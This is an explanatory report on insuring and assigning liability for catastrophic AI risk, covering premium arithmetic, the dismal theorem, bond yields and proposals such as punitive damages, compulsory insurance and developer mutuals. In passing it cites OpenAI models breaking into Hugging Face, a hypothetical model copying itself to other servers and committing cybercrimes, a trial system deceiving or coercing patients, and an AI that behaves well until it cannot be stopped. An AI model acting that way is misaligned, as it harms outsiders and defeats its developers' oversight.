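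They also point to US lawsuits involving generative AI, which rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to figures published by Gallagher Re. Carrier Management notes that the data come from Testudo, which sells insurance against such lawsuits. The rise started from a low base, since few businesses used generative AI in 2021. Not every lawsuit leads to a claim that an ordinary policy would have paid. Patent cases, the largest group Insurance Journal lists at 11.9%, mostly need specialist cover. Doyle described AI claims so far as very limited.

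The article *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that insurers make good AI management a condition of full cover. Underwriters at Beazley, which insures businesses at Lloyd's, already ask customers about their AI governance before agreeing to cover them. Insuraviews expects some insurers to keep blanket exclusions while others restore cover for AI use that the customer discloses and an auditor can check. Insurers would still have to learn which precautions work, as in cyber insurance.

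The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will develop, as one did for cyberattacks. The new products support their argument about routine errors, but no product on sale comes close to covering a loss of the size that Anthropic describes in its prospectus.

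## Are catastrophic AI risks systematically underweighted?

The complaint that the world underweights AI disasters can mean three things. Insurers may charge too little for the claims they might have to pay. Developers may pay too little for the harm they might cause. Or society may take too little precaution, whoever pays for it. Evidence for one does not establish the others.

Around 1981, insurers of American nuclear reactors were probably charging enough for the claims they faced. But their liability cover stopped at about 1% of the worst-case property damage, so the premiums reflected little of the possible harm. Neither fact shows whether the reactors were safe enough, because regulators could require precautions that would not lower premiums.

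Insurers clearly charge too little for silent AI cover, since they charge nothing extra for it. This reasoning does not apply to explicit cover for an AI catastrophe or to harm that no policy covers.

### One disaster, two prices

Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and holds a liability policy with a $500 million limit. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the expected claim is only $500,000 a year because the insurer pays nothing above the limit. Insurers reportedly told Trout that they would charge 6% to 10% of the limit, or $30 million to $50 million a year for this policy.

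| Yearly figure | Amount | The premium in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claim on the policy | $0.5 million | 60 to 100 times as much |
| Expected harm to everyone | $1 billion | 3% to 5% as much |

The part of the risk that the policy covers is overpriced, while the rest is barely priced at all. This conclusion does not depend much on the 0.1% figure. The premium exceeds the expected claim as long as the yearly chance is below 6%, and it falls short of the expected harm as long as the chance is above one in 20,000. Most of the expert estimates discussed earlier lie between those figures, although they concerned even larger disasters. A firm sceptic who puts the chance below one in 33,000 could still disagree, because even a $30 million premium would then exceed the expected harm.

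The multiple of 60 to 100 assumes that only the trillion-dollar disaster could trigger the policy. A $500 million accident would also use up the whole limit. If an accident of that size had a 3% chance of happening each year, the expected claim would be about $15 million, and the premium would be only two or three times that amount.

The high price may not mean that insurers expect a disaster. An insurer that set aside the full $500 million and paid its investors 10% a year would need $50 million a year for that alone. The pricing experiments suggest that an insurer that dislikes unclear odds might well do this. This counts against the view that insurers are complacent about AI, but only for the first $500 million of losses. The loading, however large, gives the developer no reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion.

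Buying a bigger policy would not help much. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. At a premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, that would cost $1.2 billion to $2 billion a year, more than the whole expected harm, and the insurers would still pay only 2% of the loss. This one disaster would use up nearly all of the surplus held by US property and casualty insurers, which totals around $1.1 trillion. Trout also thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which are some of the likelier forms of AI disaster.

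### Losses beyond what a firm owns

A developer also stands to lose its own assets. If it has $100 billion of them and a court would hold it liable for all the harm, its expected loss from the disaster is $100 million a year, on top of the premium. The premium and this loss together come to 13% to 15% of the expected harm, and the firm is judgment-proof for the rest.

A precaution that cost $300 million a year and halved the risk would save society $500 million a year. The developer would save only about $50 million in expected losses, plus at most $25 million if the insurer noticed the precaution and halved the premium, so it would have no financial reason to take the precaution. Trout cites strong evidence that firms behave this way when they could cause environmental damage they cannot pay for.

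A firm close to bankruptcy might even take too many precautions, which complicates the theory. Money it spends on safety is money its victims can't collect later, so the firm gets its precautions at a discount. But the discount depends on the chance of a disaster, and at 0.1% a year it is a tenth of a cent on each dollar.

Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness is not the main problem with AI developers. Trout considered whether each company could survive a $20 billion liability. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. In 2025 it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, but Anthropic has since become much richer.

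That result depends on the $20 billion figure, which Trout chose because insurers could plausibly cover it. A $1 trillion liability would exceed the net assets of every company on the list. These companies' wealth also may not last. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend roughly double that in 2026. According to the paper, the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Studies that Trout cites found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms in financial distress.

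Trout's better objection is that the theory describes a company that cares only about the assets it has now. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't run their companies much differently if each had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. A developer that expects to dominate a huge market has future profits to lose, and its founders care about things other than money.

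Developers may still take too little care, which Trout blames on other pressures. They are racing for market share, and some of their leaders believe that whoever wins will decide humanity's future. Safety research is expensive at the start and also benefits rivals who did not pay for it. An AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the company that caused it would bear only part of that harm.

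Customers push developers to fix some dangers because they don't want unreliable products, but they have much less influence over accidents that hurt outsiders. Trout's example is a model that copies itself to other servers while its developer is still testing it, and then commits major cybercrimes. OpenAI's models did something similar on a smaller scale when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the incident didn't involve a failure in any product a customer had bought.

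### Disasters that leave nobody to sue

Human extinction would produce no insurance claims, so its expected claim is zero even under a policy with no limit. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem. Nobody could hold the developer to account afterwards or collect from a government that had promised to pay.

The people who run AI companies don't want to die, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful, but their own deaths would be a small part of the harm. A company with 5,000 staff employs about one in every 1.6 million of the people whose lives are at stake. If it weighed only its employees' lives against its profits, it would accept far more risk than everyone else would want.

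A better reply is Trout's argument that reducing the risk of survivable catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction, as far as the two are correlated. Some precautions, such as stronger barriers around models under test, would help with both. The argument is weaker for an AI system that behaves well until nobody can stop it, because that failure might not be preceded by smaller disasters that courts could punish or insurers could price.

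### Probabilities too small to notice

People often fail to insure against rare, severe losses even when the cover is a good deal. Trout draws on prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people make risky choices. In that theory, people either round a very small probability down to zero or greatly exaggerate it. Those who round it down will skip precautions as well as insurance.

How far ahead people look also matters. A 0.1% chance each year adds up to about 3% over 30 years, but a manager who stays in the job for four years faces only a 0.4% chance of a disaster in that time. Similarly, the one-in-200 capital rule does not require insurers to hold enough capital to survive rarer disasters.

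The same theory can also predict too much concern. Worry makes people pay attention to small risks they would otherwise dismiss, and vivid events seem more likely than they are. Few hazards are as vivid as AI causing human extinction. Insurers charge more when the odds are unclear, so they do not treat the risk as zero.

The leading developers don't seem to round the risk down either. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. Founders are more likely to be too optimistic about their own companies. They may judge the average danger correctly but each believe that their own company is safer than average, and if they all believe this, most of them are wrong.

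The dispute over the probability of an AI catastrophe makes it hard to prove that anyone is neglecting the risk. A legislator who ignores it may have rounded a real risk down to zero, or may agree with the sceptics, whose median estimate works out at about one in 64,000 a year. The vote would be the same in either case, and we could call the sceptical legislator biased only if we knew the true probability.

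### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The worked example stops at $1 trillion, but larger disasters are possible. How much they add to expected harm depends on how quickly their probability falls as their size increases. The table shows how much each size of disaster adds to expected harm per year, assuming that a $1 trillion disaster has a 0.1% chance and that each tenfold increase in size cuts the chance by the factor shown.

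| Size of disaster | Chance falls 100-fold | Chance falls 10-fold | Chance falls 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $100 trillion | $0.01 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

An analyst can ignore the largest disasters when the chance falls 100-fold, but when it falls only fivefold, they make up most of the expected harm, and the total depends on how large a disaster the analyst includes. The difference hardly affects the insurer. Even in the fivefold case, the expected claim on the $500 million policy rises only from $0.5 million to $0.62 million.

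Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued that some catastrophes belong in the last column and that more data will not move them out of it. His 2009 paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, starts from the fact that an extra dollar is worth more to someone poor. If consumption falls to a fraction C of today's level, the value of an extra unit rises to C^(−γ) times its current level, where γ measures aversion to risk. With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a person living on 1% of today's consumption as it is to a person now.

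Weitzman then asks how much consumption society should give up today for one more certain unit in the future. The answer is the average of that value over everything that might happen:

E[M] = β ∫ e^(−γy) f(y) dy

Here y is the growth in consumption (the logarithm of C), f(y) is its probability distribution, and β discounts the future. If y is normally distributed with a known spread, probability falls so quickly as outcomes get worse that E[M] is finite.

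In practice, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and ordinary years can't show them how likely the worst year is. Once the formula allows for that uncertainty, the normal distribution becomes a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fatter tails. The probability of a collapse then shrinks only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. The exponential growth outweighs the falling probability, so E[M] is infinite however many observations there are, a result known as the dismal theorem.

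Taken literally, society should give up almost everything it has to be a little safer. Weitzman does not recommend that. He assumes instead that consumption cannot fall below a floor D, at which civilisation in effect dies, and ties the floor to a number λ for how much society values its survival:

D = [1 + λ(γ − 1)]^(−1/(γ−1))

Economists estimate a similar number for individuals from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, and Weitzman takes it to be roughly 100 times yearly consumption. With γ = 2, this puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption, where an extra unit of consumption is worth 10,000 times as much as it is today. If λ is 1,000, the floor falls to about 0.1%, and the extra unit is worth a million times as much. The floor makes E[M] finite, but E[M] then depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows. Other ways of cutting off the worst outcomes have the same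 drawback.

The only exception Weitzman accepts to his theorem is solid prior knowledge that limits the total damage. An insurer has this knowledge because its policy limits what it pays, so the theorem does not support the claim that premiums are too low. It is relevant to whether society takes enough precaution, since society's losses have no such limit.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who built some of the first economic models of climate change, responded to the dismal theorem in two papers. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) explains those conditions with a simpler model.

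Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction C of its normal level is proportional to C^a. Each time C halves, that chance shrinks by a factor of 2^a, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows by a factor of 2^γ, where γ measures aversion to risk. If a is 3 and γ is 2, each halving adds half as much to the expected value of an extra unit as the one before, and the total stays finite. If γ is 4, each halving adds twice as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. A fat tail therefore produces the dismal result only if it is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

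Nordhaus estimated a from the economic records of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For declines of more than about 15%, the estimate was 4.2, well above the usual value of 2 for γ. For declines of more than 70%, it was 2.4, with a standard error of about 0.75, so a true value below 2 is quite possible. Nordhaus's paper has a wider margin because it treats a as the exponent of the probability density, although the estimates are for the tail. He concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun".

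These records are poor evidence about AI. The worst cases were mostly wars and commodity slumps in single countries, and the rest of the world could still trade and send aid. No such record can include a disaster that ended record-keeping. Nordhaus could also use ice cores to put an upper bound on how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, but there is no equivalent evidence for AI.

His other two objections apply better. The first is that if zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth is one in 10^1,000,000. Nobody believes that, so the value of avoiding extinction must be large but finite.

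The second is that the theorem does not cover policies for reducing the risk. A terrible risk that nobody can reduce has no bearing on what to do. With λ at 100, removing a 0.1% chance of extinction this year would be worth about a tenth of a year's consumption. Removing the sceptics' one in 64,000 chance would still be worth about 0.16% of a year's consumption, which for the whole world is on the order of $100 billion. Even a sceptic's estimate could thus justify a lot of spending, but only on measures that work, and people who agree on the probability may disagree about how much a given precaution reduces the risk.

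*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes, even under its more conservative assumptions, that society invests far too little in AI safety research. But its results are extremely sensitive to how risk-averse humanity is, as Weitzman and Nordhaus would both expect.

Later work on climate has not settled the dispute. *Testing the dismal theorem* applied a statistical test to three climate-economy models. Two did not support the theorem, but the third did when it gave the distant future enough weight. Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. Nordhaus accepted that extreme events deserve careful attention, and his examples included asteroids, financial meltdowns and "robotic enslavement".

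### Do interest rates show fear of AI?

Financial markets might reveal what investors believe about AI catastrophe without anyone having to ask them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the best place to look is long-term real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money. In the simplest model,

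r = ρ + p + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, p is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the growth rate. Share prices are harder to read, because faster growth may raise them while extinction risk lowers them.

Rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument online. They thought either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly wrong. They later found that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth. This supports the half of the argument about growth, but there is no comparable record for extinction.

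Interest rates are also too imprecise a measure to settle the dispute over AI risk. In the formula, a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction adds only 0.1 percentage points to the rate. The median AI expert's estimate of a 3% chance, spread evenly over the years to 2100, adds 0.04 points, and the worried forecasters' 20% adds 0.29. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in _Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?_, report that many estimates of the underlying US real rate have risen by about a full point since 2020, and that neither AI news nor government borrowing explains most of the rise. An investor could hardly detect a 0.04-point effect within that rise. A 20% chance of extinction within ten years would be easier to detect, since it would add about 2.2 points.

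Markets may also be slow to price a risk that is hard to profit from. A trader who expects extinction can bet that interest rates will rise, but benefits only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the gains.

Recent evidence has made this question harder to answer. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases when forecasters on Metaculus brought forward their predicted date for general AI. If investors feared that faster progress meant extinction, or hoped it meant explosive growth, yields should have risen.

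Under a simple model, the average release lowered investors' yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, lowered expected growth, or did some of both. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. If the whole effect were a change in that probability, it would have fallen by 2.9 points over 30 releases, so it must have started at 2.9% a year or more. That is about ten times the yearly equivalent of the worried forecasters' estimate, which makes this interpretation hard to believe.

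Andrews and Farboodi test whether extinction risk alone could explain the result. Ordinary government bonds and inflation-linked ones would both be worthless if everyone were dead, so a change in the chance of extinction should move both prices in the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio moved for longer-term bonds, so investors must have changed their minds about something else as well.

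Economists have several possible explanations for the fall in yields. AI may shift wealth towards people who save more of it, which pushes rates down. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers an alternative to the view that investors have become more pessimistic about growth, and related work by the same team suggests that AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear matching change in the price of insurance against a US default. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates these explanations by showing that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

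The larger problem for insurers is that fear of extinction raises interest rates, but fear of a disaster people survive can lower them. Someone who fears losing half their income in an AI catastrophe has a good reason to save, and a safe bond that still pays out afterwards becomes more valuable. Fear of the $1 trillion disaster in the worked example would therefore probably lower rates. If investors began to fear both extinction and a disaster like this, the two effects could cancel out and leave rates unchanged.

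## Could liability, compulsory insurance or a mutual make AI developers bear the cost?

In the earlier example, a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster and could halve that risk for $300 million a year. The precaution would reduce society's expected losses by $500 million a year, but the developer would save only about $50 million in expected losses of its own assets and at most $25 million in insurance premiums. Legal scholars and insurance specialists have proposed several ways to close that gap. Courts could award more for smaller accidents, and governments could make developers buy insurance or form their own insurer. Rival developers could pay what the responsible one cannot, or investors could take on part of the risk.

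### Damages for accidents that could have been worse

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) argues that courts should apply strict liability to AI developers, so that a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Tort law covers wrongs other than broken contracts, such as car crashes and medical errors. Under it, someone harmed by an AI system would normally have to prove negligence by naming a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts do not count leaving the system unbuilt as such a precaution. US courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous.

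Strict liability does little for the victims of a disaster that bankrupts the developer or leaves nobody to sue. Weil therefore proposes that courts make developers pay earlier, through punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation. If a small accident showed that a developer was also risking a much larger one, the court would charge the developer for the larger risk too.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer was lucky that the system revealed its flaw in this way. Each victim's punitive damages, S, would be

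S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for any court to make the developer pay for. C_P is the victim's ordinary compensation, and C_T is all the harm the developer should have expected to compensate. The elasticity E_P measures how closely the victim's injury is tied to the larger risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the larger risk, and 0.2 if they cut the larger risk by only 10%. E_A is the average elasticity across all the injuries.

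In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil imagines a system with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, a figure US regulators use, those deaths would cost $10 trillion, so the expected cost, N, is $1 billion. Suppose the trial system does $20 million of harm to patients and also overcharges hospitals $80 million through billing errors, which are less closely tied to the larger risk.

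| | Patients | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $20 million | $80 million |
| Share of all compensation | 20% | 80% |
| Elasticity (weighted average 0.4) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Punitive damages | $500 million | $500 million |

The punitive damages total N. The patients receive $25 in punitive damages for each dollar of their compensation, and the hospitals receive $6.25. A fix that stopped the overcharging but left the risk of mass deaths unchanged would save the developer $80 million in compensation and nothing in punitive damages. A fix that halved the risk of mass deaths would save the developer $500 million, even if it prevented neither of the smaller harms.

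A court would also have to decide which disasters belong in N. Weil says current insurance policies cover at most about $10 billion, although the original paper put the limit at $1 trillion. Weil would start with a low limit and let developers raise it by proving they can insure more. A developer that bought a $100 billion policy would owe punitive damages only for the risk of disasters that cause more damage than that.

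### How common the warnings must be

The example assumes that the smaller accidents were certain to happen. If the developer could have expected only a 10% chance of them, C_T falls from $100 million to $10 million and the punitive damages rise to $10 billion, so the developer pays ten times as much but one-tenth as often. At a 1% chance, the punitive damages are $100 billion, which is everything the developer in the earlier example owns. If the smaller accidents are any less likely, the developer cannot pay in full, and the judgment-proof problem returns. The scheme therefore works fully in this case only if the smaller accidents are at least 100 times as likely as the disaster.

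Including the risk of extinction makes this much harder. Weil also imagines a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which adds $80 billion to N if each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million. The developer could then barely pay the award even if a warning accident was certain, and would owe $810 billion if the chance of such an accident was 10%.

Trout objects that accidents correlated with uninsurable disasters may be hard to find. Weil accepts much of this, conceding in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the scheme would work poorly if developers expected few warnings. He also lists risks that give no warning among the limits of liability in a piece for the Institute for Law & AI. An obvious example is an AI system that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

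Some dangerous failures do give warnings. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and did limited damage, but in a way that suggested a larger risk. However, developers facing huge awards might prevent such incidents without making their systems much safer, for example by fixing only the behaviour that led to a lawsuit. Weil gives this danger as the reason the elasticity should weigh heavily in the formula.

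### Juries and lawyers

Juries would have to estimate N, with each side's experts disputing the other's. Jurors would ask what a reasonable developer should have believed when it released the system, since neither side knew then how it would fail. Trout expects the estimates to be improvised and to vary widely between cases. Weil replies that the estimates don't need to be accurate as long as juries don't systematically err in one direction, because a developer responds to the average damages it expects to pay. Weil also argues, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that any programme to reduce AI risk relies at least implicitly on an estimate of how large the risk is.

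Weil's reply about averages holds only if the developer can pay the awards in full. If the correct award is $81 billion, and half of juries award nothing while the other half award $162 billion, the average award is correct. But a developer with $100 billion could pay only $100 billion of the larger award, so it would pay $50 billion on average.

Trout also thinks developers might find lawyers a less risky investment than safety. A legal team that cut an expected award of $81 billion by 1% would save the developer $810 million. Money spent on safety might do more, but its effect on the award would depend on whether a jury, years later, believed the precaution had worked.

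US law would have to change first. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on harm that did not happen. The Constitution also limits how far they can exceed compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be acceptable, and the patients in the example receive 25 times theirs. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. Legislatures can also set a rule before the first accident, whereas courts have to wait for a case.

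### When insurance reduces harm

Weil pairs punitive damages with compulsory insurance. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the notice for one of Weil's talks, the amount of cover required would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could train or release a system only if an insurer would cover it at a price the developer could afford. This gives the insurer, a more cautious decision-maker, a say, and might help where a developer's leaders expect few warning accidents.

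Insurance can also make a developer less careful. Suppose its accidents would cause $100 million of expected harm a year without insurance, and being insured makes it careless enough to add $20 million. If the insurer's inspections and conditions prevent $50 million of that harm, the total falls to $70 million. If they prevent only $10 million, the total is $110 million, which is more than it would have been without the policy.

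Trout proposes two steps for predicting which will happen. The first is to ask what already makes firms too careless, such as racing rivals to market or being unable to pay the damages they could owe, since insurers can improve matters only if something is wrong. The second is to ask whether insurers are likely to act on it. Trout finds the most room for improvement in rare, large accidents that hurt people other than a firm's customers, because customers already punish firms for bad products.

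Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made it worse or helped only slightly, while cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking tanks seems to have reduced harm. Insurers told Trout that they give far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. Inspecting one customer with a $1 billion policy also costs less than inspecting 1,000 customers with $1 million policies.

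Competition between insurers can weaken prevention. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival that can charge less because it did not pay for the work. Trout cites evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. Car insurers have partly solved the problem by jointly funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which tests vehicles. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory insurance for AI developers because an insurer that pays the claims wants honest safety ratings.

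Trout's framework also identifies harms that insurers handle badly. Insurers struggle when injuries appear decades later, as with asbestos, because the careless customer may no longer exist by then. Deliberate harm creates further difficulties. Kidnap insurance, for example, can make its holders more attractive to kidnappers. Deliberate misuse of AI to build a weapon would be a hard case, although the developer's failure to prevent it might be an accident.

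### A narrow mandate or a broad one

A law that simply required AI companies to carry insurance might achieve little. Trout compares a broad, shallow mandate with a narrow, deep one.

| | Mandate Trout rejects | Mandate Trout proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, many of them small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
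| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for infrastructure collapse, mass-casualty weapons or widespread failures of AI agents |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Financially strong insurers, but no captive owned solely by the developer |

Insurers would probably supply the first kind. They would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and wait for claims to show whether their prices were right. The largest developers would use captive insurers, so no outsider would examine them. Insurers would also move AI losses out of ordinary policies faster, so businesses would at least know more clearly what their policies covered.

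The narrow mandate would force someone to study the worst risks before anyone made a claim. It should also concentrate the work on a handful of companies, which an insurer could get to know well. But insurers would probably not voluntarily sell much more than $500 million of this cover, so unless the law also created a supplier, it could stop AI development, which Trout does not want.

Even this mandate would make developers pay for little of the harm they risk. A $2 billion policy would cover 0.2% of a $1 trillion disaster. It would cost $120 million to $200 million a year if insurers charged the 6% to 10% of the limit that they quoted for smaller policies. If the insurer halved the premium for a developer that took the precaution in the earlier example, the developer would save at most $100 million in premiums and $50 million in expected losses of its own assets. Together, these savings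 would be at most $150 million, half of what the precaution costs.

Trout suggests that larger limits would add little, because beyond some level of damage developers stop responding to a bigger potential bill. Nobody knows where that level is. The better argument for the mandate is that an insurer could refuse cover until the developer took the precaution. This would work even if the premium were too low to change the developer's behaviour. The insurer would then be acting as a licensing authority, so the mandate's effect would depend largely on how well the insurer can judge safety.

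Compulsory insurance also depends on developers being held liable. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, criticises the idea that insurance alone would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. If courts seldom hold developers responsible, a liability insurer expects few claims, charges low premiums and has little reason to inspect the developers.

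### An insurer owned by the developers

Trout would prefer developers to get their insurance from a mutual owned by the frontier developers. If they would not form one, the government could threaten to make insurance companies cover them jointly through a pool, probably at a higher price. Trout and colleagues also list a mutual among the institutions that the worst AI risks may require. They advise ordinary insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply AI models, which would make the developers' own cover more important to the developers' customers.

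Mutuals account for most of the well-known cases of insurers making an industry safer. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist give the example of the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. It encouraged building in brick, spread advice on preventing fires and helped improve firefighters' equipment. Members of a mutual keep the savings when losses fall. They also know their own trade, which makes them harder to mislead than an outside insurer.

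An AI mutual could set minimum standards, send inspectors to its members, and charge more to those that did badly. Suppose five developers each pay $100 million a year and the mutual has saved $1 billion when one of them causes a $2 billion loss. If the rules let it bill members for the rest, each owes another $200 million, including the four that did nothing wrong. That risk would give members a good reason to check on one another.

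The main precedent for an AI mutual is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which American power companies formed after the Three Mile Island accident. Trout suggests that AI developers could lend engineers to a mutual, as the nuclear industry has done in similar programmes. The engineers would bring knowledge that ordinary insurers lack.

The comparison is imperfect because the nuclear mutual mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of lost power. A power company already has a strong interest in keeping its reactor intact. An AI mutual would cover harm to other people, and under Trout's framework moral hazard is usually worse for that kind of insurance. Liability insurance for American reactors comes instead from a pool formed by insurance companies, which is closer to Trout's second choice.

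In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani present policymakers with the idea of a mutual for AI developers. They argue that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, so nobody investigates what went wrong. The mutual they propose would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool money for safety research. Developers could do these things through an industry association, but a mutual would also put their own money at risk.

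Kvist and Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. Trout (2026) says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the underlying research was finished before Trout joined. Developers would own the mutual, but a law requiring cover would still create demand for people who can assess AI risk. The 2026 report by Trout and colleagues also has contributors from insurers, the broker Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their interests differ, since insurers want premiums and developers want them to be low.

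That conflict would continue inside the mutual. Members could keep premiums down by making their systems safer or by agreeing to underprice one another's risks. Trout would require the mutual to hold a high credit rating to guard against this. But a rating agency would also have to judge whether the mutual could survive an AI disaster, and it would have no better estimate of how likely one is.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and federal reinsurance for the largest losses. Such a pool would have more claims to learn from than one covering catastrophes, but less reason to study disasters that have never happened.

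### Making rivals pay the rest

A mutual's policies cover damages only up to a limit. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other frontier developers pay any damages the responsible one could not. The proposal is modelled on the state guaranty associations that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, estimated from figures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

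Suppose five developers each have $100 billion, and one of them causes the $1 trillion disaster. Together they could pay victims $500 billion, while the one responsible could pay only $100 billion. The table shows who would gain from the $300 million precaution that halves the risk.

| Yearly saving in expected damages | Ordinary liability | Shared liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that takes the precaution | $50 million | $50 million |
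| Its four rivals together | Nothing | $200 million |
| Industry total | $50 million | $250 million |

The whole industry would still save less than the precaution costs. If the precaution cost $200 million, the industry would gain from it, but only if the rivals helped pay. Friedman expects them to negotiate safety agreements, share technical tools and audit each other, and suggests that Congress exempt such cooperation from antitrust law. They might also form mutuals, as many large American law firms have done despite competing for clients.

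The proposed formula might not reward caution very well, because computing power and revenue mostly measure size. A large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one, and testing its models more thoroughly would not reduce its share unless the formula also measured testing.

Sharing the bill could also create moral hazard. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has exhausted its own assets. Friedman also sees reasons to rescue a developer earlier, for example if it was about to make a safety breakthrough, and suggests that its rivals' help could be a loan. Even without sharing, judgment-proof firms leave part of the losses they cause to the public, which has less power than rival developers to monitor them.

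### What a catastrophe bond would reveal

Investors could supply money that insurers will not. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds like those that cover hurricanes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly return, called a coupon. If a specified disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards the damages.

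The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year. Investors would want a coupon of 10% to 14%, enough to cover that loss and pay them another four to six times as much for taking an unfamiliar risk. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million. The article suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

A safety index would raise or lower each developer's coupon. Halving a coupon of $10 million a year would save a developer $5 million, which could hardly pay for serious precautions. Leading developers spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, according to the article. The index might still be useful if it made developers publish test results and accept outside audits.

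A traded bond would also give the public a price for AI risk, but not a clear probability. Suppose an all-or-nothing bond sells with a 12% coupon. If investors want an extra return of twice the expected loss, they think the yearly chance of the disaster is 4%. If they want five times the expected loss, they think it is 2%, and if they want 11 times, 1%. Outsiders cannot tell which of these is true. Investors may want a particularly large extra return here because an AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of their technology shares.

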